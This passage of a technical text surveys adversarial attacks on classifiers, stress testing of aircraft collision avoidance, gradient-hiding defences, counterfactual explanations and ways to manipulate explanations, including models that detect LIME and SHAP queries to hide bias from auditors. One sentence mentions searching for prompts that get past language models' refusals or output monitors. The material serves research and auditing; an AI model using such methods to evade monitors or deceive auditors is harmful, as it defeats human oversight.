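If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate each slope by changing one number in the input slightly, running the model again, and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so estimating the whole gradient takes 3,073 runs, including one on the unchanged picture. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass give all the slopes. The attacker could also skip the gradient estimate and try random changes, keeping those that raise the loss, but many runs would be wasted on changes that don't.

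Attackers can avoid most of the queries by building a substitute for the target model. As Liu and colleagues explain, the attacker trains a second model to approximate the target, uses the substitute's gradients to find adversarial inputs, and tries those inputs on the target. This often works because different models tend to fail on the same adversarial inputs.

The choice of substitute makes a large difference. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their photograph network directly with seven steps, its accuracy was 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they computed them on a version trained only on ordinary pictures. The network scored 87.3% without any attack, so a tester who had only the last substitute would have concluded that it was almost immune.

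### Swapping characters and words

The sign attack doesn't work directly on text, because nobody can make a letter 1% more like another letter. In *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), the researchers found a way to use the gradient anyway. Their classifier represents each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character actually present is 1, and the rest are 0. Changing an "a" to a "b" lowers the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for "b" from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

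∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾,

where the two slopes belong to the entries for "b" and "a" at that position.

One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every possible swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and an attacker without gradients would have to run the model on each one to compare them all.

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between two quite different inputs, so its estimates are only approximate. HotFlip makes a promising swap, recomputes the gradient on the changed text, and looks for the next swap. It uses beam search, which keeps several partly changed versions of the text at once, because the best first swap may not be part of the best combination of swaps.

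Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted news stories into four subjects. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the township of Soweto changed the prediction from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. Random character changes guided only by queries succeeded less often. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

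Swapping whole words is harder, because the new word can change the right answer. If "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie", a classifier should change its prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have similar internal representations and the same part of speech, and ruled out changes to common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. The stricter rules may explain most of the drop from the character-level results, although the classifiers and tasks also differed.

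HotFlip is still in use. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares its swaps with random swaps at the same positions in current kinds of language models, to trace how each disturbs the model's internal computation. Attackers also search for prompts that get past a language model's refusals or a monitor that checks its outputs.

### The most probable path to a failure

A system that keeps aircraft apart acts repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next, whereas a classifier gives one answer to one input. A tester who can choose everything else in the scene can almost always cause a crash, but engineers learn little from a crash that no driver could avoid, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment.

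Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most probable failure. Their method runs the system in a simulator and chooses a disturbance uₜ at each moment, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. A probability model specifies how likely each disturbance is in the current state sₜ. The search is

maximise p(u₀ | s₀) × p(u₁ | s₁) × … × p(u_T | s_T),

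subject to the simulation ending in a failure.

The researchers gave this problem to a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product above. At the end, the program gets a bonus if the system failed, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the simulation missed a failure. Without this penalty, two aircraft passing 600 feet apart would get the same final reward as two passing miles apart, so the final reward wouldn't show whether the program was getting closer to a failure.

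The search needs no access to the system's code. It controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, and the same seeds always produce the same encounter.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, running 2,000 simulations for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, and the pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft.

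The search chose the disturbances, so the 18% does not estimate how often the system fails in the air. Lee and colleagues also report ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters using another version of ACAS X, in which the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 5,700. Random simulation estimates how often failures happen, while the search finds examples for engineers to study, but these are only as realistic as the probability model. In some failures, the pilot flew in the opposite direction to the instruction before obeying it. Real pilots do not normally do this, but the simulated pilots could continue their randomly generated manoeuvres during the response delay.

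An extension of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one fails. This helps check whether a new version has introduced a problem. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same search for likely failures to ships' control systems. Reinforcement learning can also train an opponent to beat a strong Go program.

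Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in the other 82 encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or the search had missed one. A different search algorithm might have settled some of these cases. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than the tree search Lee and colleagues used, and was more efficient.

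### Defences that hide the gradient

A failed search is even weaker evidence if the model's designers have disabled the search, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the measured slope is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and fails to find an input that fools the model, even though a larger change could still push pixels to different brightness levels and alter the answer.

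Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine defences' designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients that attackers could not use. Athalye and colleagues found three causes, and a way round each:

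- The gradient may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Because the rounded picture is close to the original, the attacker can often simply pretend that the rounding step returned its input unchanged.
- The defence may alter the picture at random, so that each gradient differs from the last. The attacker computes many gradients under different random alterations and averages them.
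- The defence may process the picture through a long loop before classifying it, so that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting pictures unchanged.

These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences while staying within the perturbation limits that each defence's designers had set. Without added adversarial training, the six had accuracies between 0% and 9% under attack. The seventh still had an accuracy of 55%. Athalye and colleagues showed that the principle behind it offered no protection, but imperfections in the actual system kept their attack from fully succeeding.

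The training method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients. Its accuracy on colour photographs was 47% under the new tests, close to the 45.8% they had reported. This independent result makes their figure much more credible.

Attack results that break any of the following rules can reveal a hidden gradient. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with queries alone. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early case that broke the second rule, in which networks trained on sign attacks resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. Random guessing should not find failures that a gradient search misses. An attack should succeed more often as the limit on the perturbation rises, and it should always succeed when there is no limit.

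The last test is especially useful because the right answer is known in advance. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label. The earlier paper's evaluation used only the sign attack, which was evidently too weak.

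A defence can pass all of these checks and still fail against an untried attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none exists.

### Certified bounds

The defender's claim is about the largest loss anywhere in S. Every attack gives a lower limit on that maximum, since the maximum is at least as high as any loss an attack finds. A certified bound is an upper limit, proved mathematically without searching for individual perturbations. If the upper limit is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

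For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. If each input may change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For the 1,000-input classifier, the absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so its score of +2 can fall by at most 100ε. If ε is below 0.02, the score stays positive and no attack can flip the answer. If ε is 0.05, the score can fall by as much as 5, which is how far the attack described earlier lowered it.

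In a network, the slopes vary from place to place, so this calculation isn't enough. A simple alternative is to work out the range of values each activation could take if the inputs varied within their limits, and to pass these ranges from layer to layer to get a range that must contain the true score. But this range can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units always compute the same number, somewhere between 0 and 2, and the score is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The score is always 1, but a program that tracks the two ranges separately has to allow for the first unit being 0 while the second is 2, so it reports that the score could be as low as −1.

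Failing to certify a model therefore doesn't prove that it has a flaw, just as failing to attack it doesn't prove that it has none. Lee and colleagues make the same point about programs that search for mathematical proofs of safety. If the program finds a proof, the property holds for everything the mathematical model covers, but otherwise the question remains open. They add that exhaustive methods are hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often apply them to simplified versions or to parts of the system. A certificate also covers only the changes in S, so a guarantee about small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign.

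### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers resist attack considerably better than they did in 2017 but remain vulnerable. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attack. RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The best model was right on 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones, using the same colour photographs and the same limit of 8 as Mądry and colleagues, who had reported 45.8% under a different attack. The 98 models tested under this limit averaged 53.44% on attacked pictures. The newest models in the analysis date from 2024.

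On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and more classes, the 30 models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack, even though the limit was only half as large. Making the models robust also lowered their accuracy on unaltered photographs to an average of 73.12%, which was 8.52 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same architecture.

Even these figures should count as upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Eleven of these classifiers scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent. One classifier's accuracy was 48.4% under projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

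The robustness of language models is harder to sum up in one figure, because no simple limit on the number of changed characters or words guarantees that a text keeps its meaning. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marked students' answers. Paraphrasing an answer or adding hyphens made little difference to the model's accuracy. Typing errors, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words lowered it, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. But in two correct answers that the model had marked wrong, the researchers found that a synonym could change the meaning or break the grammar. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable marks for worse answers.

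In that experiment, a program altered the text automatically, and nobody selected the changes to make the model fail. The results are evidence of how the model handles accidental noise in one marking task. A deliberate search could have found larger drops.

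## Counterfactual explanations and how they differ from attacks

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's output by describing a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have accepted her if her debts had been £7,500 lower. The change can explain the original output because it shows something that output depended on. Attacks use the same kind of search, changing an input until the model gives a different answer.

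### The nearest input with the wanted output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations during a debate over whether European data protection law entitles them to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires knowing how the model works inside. Their method finds the altered input x′ that solves

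min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The original input is x, f is the trained model with fixed parameters, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises the gap between f(x′) and y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets how much the gap counts compared with distance. Maximising over λ forces f(x′) to equal y′, because if any gap remained, raising λ would increase the total without limit. In practice, a program solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues started each search from several random inputs and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

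Suppose a bank's model computes a score of 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and debts of £20,000 scores 0.4 and is refused. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the best counterfactual x′ scores 0.68 when λ, the weight on reaching the target score of 1, is 1. It scores 0.94 when λ is 10 and 0.99 when λ is 100. As λ grows, the change approaches about £3,400 more income and £5,400 less debt.

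Other distances give other answers, although the model and the applicant stay the same.

| What the search minimises | Change in income | Change in debt |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | about +£3,400 | about −£5,400 |
| Sum of the changes | none | −£7,500 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by that feature's typical spread | +£12,000 | none |
| Largest single change | about +£4,600 | about −£4,600 |

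Minimising the sum puts the whole change into debt, because a pound of debt moves the score more than a pound of income. Straight-line distance penalises one large change more than two smaller ones, so it spreads the change over both. The third row assumes that a typical applicant is £20,000 from the median income and £5,000 from the median debt. Relative to those spreads, earning £12,000 more is a change of 0.6 and owing £7,500 less is a change of 1.5, so the search now changes income. The second answer would lead an applicant to think the bank had refused her because of her debts, and the third because of her income.

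Wachter and colleagues recommended the distance in the third row because it changes few features and allows for features that naturally vary a lot. They compared distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, which was recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For one black student with a below-average prediction, they searched for the nearest input with an average prediction.

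| Search | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared straight-line distance | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Same distance, race limited to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Recommended distance, race limited to 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race of −0.3 is meaningless, and a grade average of 5.3 is above the top of the usual four-point scale. The last answer at least describes a possible student. It is useless as advice, since nobody can change their race to get a better prediction, but it is good evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race, because one counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on. The searches for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network used it.

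### When the nearest answer is an attack

The equal changes in the last row of the loan table are the same as those made by the sign attack. Wachter and colleagues described the result of another attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters an image's label, as "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

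Some researchers have used attacks directly as explanations. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, Rahnama and Tseng ran projected gradient descent on a picture, divided the picture into segments, and reported the segments containing the pixels that changed most. To test whether these pixels mattered, they attacked only the 30% of input features with the most extreme changes, which cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 7%. Attacking only the other 70% left accuracy at 88%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack had also moved the first group of features furthest.

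Such a map still doesn't show what the change means. Anyone can understand "£7,500 less debt" as a reason, but a person can't make sense of the perturbation that leads a classifier to label a panda a "gibbon". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that the two kinds of change are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in the inputs, because a single pixel value doesn't mean anything to people the way debt does. They conclude that good explanations of deep networks will require interpreting what the hidden layers represent.

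Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that attacks also exist where every input has a plain meaning. A loan applicant could claim two more pets than she has, if pets raise the model's score and the bank doesn't check. He proposes instead that an adversarial input must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier correctly labeled every picture that has a right answer, a search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9. That 9 would be a counterfactual, but no adversarial input would exist.

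Searches on images usually return attacks instead of counterfactual explanations, partly because photographs of different classes are far apart and the training data cover a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest input with a different label will therefore probably be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

Other researchers have proposed that the difference is plausibility or perceptibility. Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Others pointed out that attackers try to hide their changes, while explainers want people to see them. Freiesleben replies that these are differences in aims, since an attacker may prefer a realistic input, and someone may want an explanation to deceive the model. Examples show that the three properties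 can occur separately.

| Changed input | Is the new output right? | Is the input plausible? | Can people see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with £7,500 less debt gets the loan | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant gets the loan by inventing two pets | No, if the refusal was right | Yes | Yes, but the bank may not check it |
| Altered panda labelled "gibbon" | No | No | No |
| Wolf without snow labelled "husky" | No | Yes | Yes |
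| 3 redrawn as a 9 and labelled "9" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Freiesleben's test is hard to apply to the first row because the right answer depends on whether the altered applicant would repay, and she doesn't exist. He accepts that some inputs have no true label. The wolf example is both a counterfactual and an adversarial input, and it reveals more than any other row about what a model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on snow, and removing the snow shows this because the new answer is wrong. Plausibility and visibility therefore matter more for studying a model than whether it gets the changed input right.

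Freiesleben's second, minor difference is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input. An attack still works if it changes more than necessary. But if an explanation included both a higher salary and a different gender when the higher salary alone would have been enough to change the decision, the applicant would wrongly think that her gender had counted against her.

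### Keeping generated images realistic

For images, searching only for a nearby input with a different label isn't enough, since a tiny perturbation meets both conditions. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to explain a classifier that resists small perturbations, so that changing the label requires a more meaningful change to the image. But such classifiers are often considerably less accurate, and explaining one doesn't explain the ordinary classifier that a hospital or company uses. The other is to leave the classifier alone and restrict the search to images that an image generator could produce.

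Many recent methods use diffusion models, which are generators trained to remove noise from images. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME uses the classifier's gradient to steer the noise removal towards the wanted class. The classifier needs clean images, so DiME usually has to run a whole denoising process on each half-finished image, which makes it slow. Another method, ACE, starts from an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to make the perturbation more meaningful.

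Newer methods need less computation. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) change only the regions that matter to the decision, and report that their method runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) train a network to move an image directly towards a chosen class. They report state-of-the-art realism and success at switching the class, with much less computation than older generators.

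Neither of those measures shows that the classifier used everything that changed. A generator that has learned that wolves usually stand on snow might add snow whenever it makes a husky more wolf-like, even if the classifier uses only the ears. The picture would be realistic and the label would switch, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the snow changed the label. An audit of skin-cancer classifiers had to solve this problem before doctors could interpret its pictures.

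### The dermatology audit

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic model, ModelDerm was an early version of a system later approved for use in Europe, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller imitation of a competition winner. None performed satisfactorily on the one test set that the researchers knew didn't overlap with any classifier's training data.

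For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. The generator received an image and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1. Its training rewarded it for meeting three conditions:

- A second network, the discriminator, could not tell the new image from a real one.
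- The classifier's output for the new image fell in the target range.
- Passing the new image back through the generator approximately recovered the original.

In the earlier version of this method, the discriminator compared generated images with real images that had received the desired prediction. This pushed the generator to copy anything those real images had in common, whether or not the classifier used it. DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare generated images with real images regardless of prediction, so training no longer pushed the generator to change attributes that didn't affect the classifier's output. As in the loan example, they also had to decide how much change was acceptable. The third condition keeps the new image similar to the original, and they lowered its weight from 100 to 3, judging by eye, until the changes were visible.

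The generator turned each original into two versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, reduced the risk of mistaking the generator's routine changes for something the classifier used. Two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts, leaving 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical ones, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Without knowing which version was labelled malignant, they recorded which looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, then mostly picked from a list built from those descriptions.

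For every classifier, the difference the dermatologists noted most often was how dark the growth was, and they noted it in most pairs. Darker growths generally pushed the prediction towards melanoma, which matches medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a growth, and some to irregular pigment patterns or a blue-white veil, all of which dermatologists use.

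The surrounding skin also affected predictions. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermatoscope images and sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Skin texture affected the predictions of Scanoma and ModelDerm. Pinker skin shifted some classifiers toward benign predictions and others toward malignant ones. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions, especially for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images cannot separate skin tone from lighting, so they don't prove that the classifiers respond to skin tone itself. Either explanation would be worrying for patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

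To test the finding about pinkness without the generator, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because an ordinary colour adjustment produced the effect. (*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models by editing their prompts.) For most of the other attributes, such as pigment patterns, no reliable tool could change the attribute alone, so those findings still depend on the generators.

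Attribution maps would probably have missed much of this. Su-In Lee, who co-led the research, said in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps are poorly suited to attributes that overlap and appear as textures and tones. The counterfactuals also have limits. Doctors can only report differences they notice and can name, and how often they report one doesn't measure how strongly it affects a classifier. The audit also covered realistic medical images, so it gives little information about unusual ones.

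### Plausibility and stability in recent work

Researchers can test plausibility more directly in tables of data than in photographs. *CONFEX* (2025) uses a standard outlier detector, which gives +1 to a counterfactual that resembles the observed data and −1 to one that doesn't. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains the model to produce more plausible counterfactuals. This lowered a measure of implausibility by around 10% on three of five real-world tables and had no significant effect on the other two. One of those two had many categorical features, which made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.

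"Stability" has several meanings in this literature. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), it means that similar people get similar explanations. *CONFEX* calls a related property "sensitivity" and uses "stability" to mean that a counterfactual still works after it is changed slightly. A loan applicant might care most about a third property, whether the advice still works after the bank updates its model.

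The nearest counterfactual is fragile in this respect because it only just reaches the threshold. Suppose the applicant repays exactly £7,500, but meanwhile the bank retrains its model, raising the weight on debt from 0.8 to 0.9. Her score is now 0.875, so the bank refuses her again, even though nobody has tried to manipulate the explanation. If she had repaid £10,000, she would score 1.1. Advice that remains valid after updates therefore tends to require larger changes from the applicant.

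*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes this trade-off adjustable by accepting a counterfactual only if a collection of models gives the desired answer an average probability above a chosen threshold. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a formal guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid if the model changes by no more than a stated amount.

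Guarantees of this kind may not cover the changes that matter in practice. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six methods designed for robustness and two standard ones under eight kinds of model change, on four tabular datasets. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, and guarantees for limited parameter changes were of little use in predicting what happened after retraining. The paper also warns against relying on a robustness score alone, because a method can look robust if it recommends very large changes or returns answers only for easy cases.

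*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes telling the applicant how far she can rely on the advice. Its example card gives the decision and the suggested change, and says the suggestion holds as long as she increases her savings enough and does not open a checking account.

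## How explanations fail under attack

An attacker can change the explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction. Someone who supplies a medical image could alter it so that the attribution map draws a doctor's attention away from a tumour. A bank could build a biased model whose explanations look harmless to a regulator. Researchers have shown that both kinds of attack work, and that some explanations mislead people even without tampering.

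### Changing the map but not the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the attack on the input as a search like the one for adversarial inputs:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)),

where δ may change each pixel by at most ε and must leave the predicted label the same. I(x) is the attribution map for image x, and D measures how much two maps differ.

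The search takes many small steps along the gradient of D. In a network with the usual zeroing steps, the slopes stay constant across small regions, so the search has no direction to follow when the map is made of slopes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the zeroing step with a smooth curve during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. One attack, which changed each pixel value by at most 8 (ε = 8), moved the bright part of a truck's saliency map to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck". Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack.

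Even with random noise of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. A viewer would notice less change than this figure suggests, because the overall shape of the maps changed little. The deliberate attacks, by contrast, moved the whole pattern.

Explanations that point to training examples were also fragile. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. When Ghorbani and colleagues altered a picture of a sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

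An attacker can also choose the new map in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term measures how far the image's map h(x′) is from the target map hᵗ. The second, weighted by γ, measures how far the network's outputs g have moved. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog so that it produced the map of a cat, and made another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

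### Why curvature matters

These attacks can change a gradient map only if the model's slopes vary with the input, so they can't work on the 1,000-input linear classifier, whose slopes are constant.

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.01, 1), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first number gets all the credit. For (1, 1.01), the output is still 1.01 but the gradient is (0, 1), so changing each number by 0.01 moves all the credit from the first to the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero switch in the same way. The Shapley rule with that baseline only changes the credits from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), because it measures the effect of removing a number altogether.

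On a graph, the points where this model outputs 1.01 form a line with a right-angled corner. The gradient always points at right angles to the line, so going round the corner turns it by 90 degrees. For an image classifier, the inputs with the same output form a surface with many dimensions. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a smooth network,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length one, λ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, and d is the distance between two inputs p and p₀ along the surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can change the map a lot.

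The formula suggests rounding off the corners. Dombrowski and colleagues computed explanations from a copy of the network in which they had replaced each zeroing step, max(0, z), with

(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz)).

A smaller β gives a gentler bend. In the two-number example with β = 1, the attack changes the credits from 0.5025 and 0.4975 to 0.4975 and 0.5025, moving only half a percent of the total credit.

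Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps are accurate both before and after an attack. The slopes change because the network itself is sensitive to the perturbation. A doctor would be wrong to assume that what mattered for one scan also matters for another that looks identical.

### A model that detects test samples

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a model's owner could, without altering inputs, hide a biased rule from an auditor who has black-box access and relies on those two methods. LIME makes its altered copies of a record from a table by adding random noise to each value, while SHAP replaces some values with typical ones. Many of the copies look unlike any real record.

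The owner starts with a biased rule f and a harmless rule ψ, and combines them:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Slack and colleagues trained a collection of 100 decision trees to distinguish real records from artificial ones, which they made by altering each real record as LIME or SHAP would. Their system then makes biased decisions about real people but returns harmless ones for most of the auditor's queries.

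The researchers used three datasets. COMPAS holds records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, labeled as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States and is used to predict whether violent crime is above the median. German Credit describes 1,000 loan customers. The biased rule used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race for the first two, and the loan rate as a percentage of income for German Credit.

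On one COMPAS record, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after it. The table shows how often the attack kept race or gender from ranking first in explanations of held-out records. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the biased decision on real records.

| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Biased decision kept (SHAP version) |
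|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

The model disguised to fool LIME made the biased decision on every held-out record, but when the target was SHAP, a quarter of the disguised model's decisions on real records in the Communities and Crime dataset no longer matched the biased rule. Slack and colleagues think that when the harmless rule uses two features, completeness (the rule that credits add up to the full change in output) makes SHAP spread credit over several features, which sometimes leaves race ranked first.

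The attack's success depends on how well the owner can detect artificial records. LIME stopped revealing race once the detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, passed about 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

The bias in these experiments was as extreme as possible. An auditor who sorted the model's real decisions by race would have seen it immediately, without any explanation method. A real model's owner would probably hide a subtler bias, which this check might miss.

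A model's owner can manipulate gradients too. Suppose two columns, x₁ and x₂, always hold the same number in real records. Three models that output x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ respectively then agree on every real record, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). The owner can pick the model whose gradient looks best. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalizes this argument. If real data lie on a surface inside the space of possible inputs, an owner can give the model any slopes at right angles to that surface without changing its outputs on real data.

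### Counterfactuals that hide a cheaper change

An auditor might instead compare how much men and women would have to change to get a loan. Searches like that of Wachter and colleagues commonly start from the applicant's own record and can return a larger change than necessary.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks to exploit the counterfactual search's sensitivity to its starting point. They optimised the model and a small input shift δ together, aiming for accurate predictions, recommended changes of similar size for both groups when the search started from real records, and much smaller changes for the favoured group when it started from records shifted by δ. In one loan example, the shift changed a man's age by half a year. The model's owner could apply the shift to men and recommend smaller changes to them, while an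 auditor who searched from the real records would find equal treatment.

In the Communities and Crime dataset, the favoured group was places where at most half of the residents were black. Wachter and colleagues' method found changes with an average distance from the original record of 35.31 for these places and 35.68 for the others. After the shift, the favoured group's average distance fell to 1.76, about a twentieth of its earlier value. Across four search methods and two datasets, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of roughly 2 to 20. The network with the largest reduction was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an unmodified one, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the modification.

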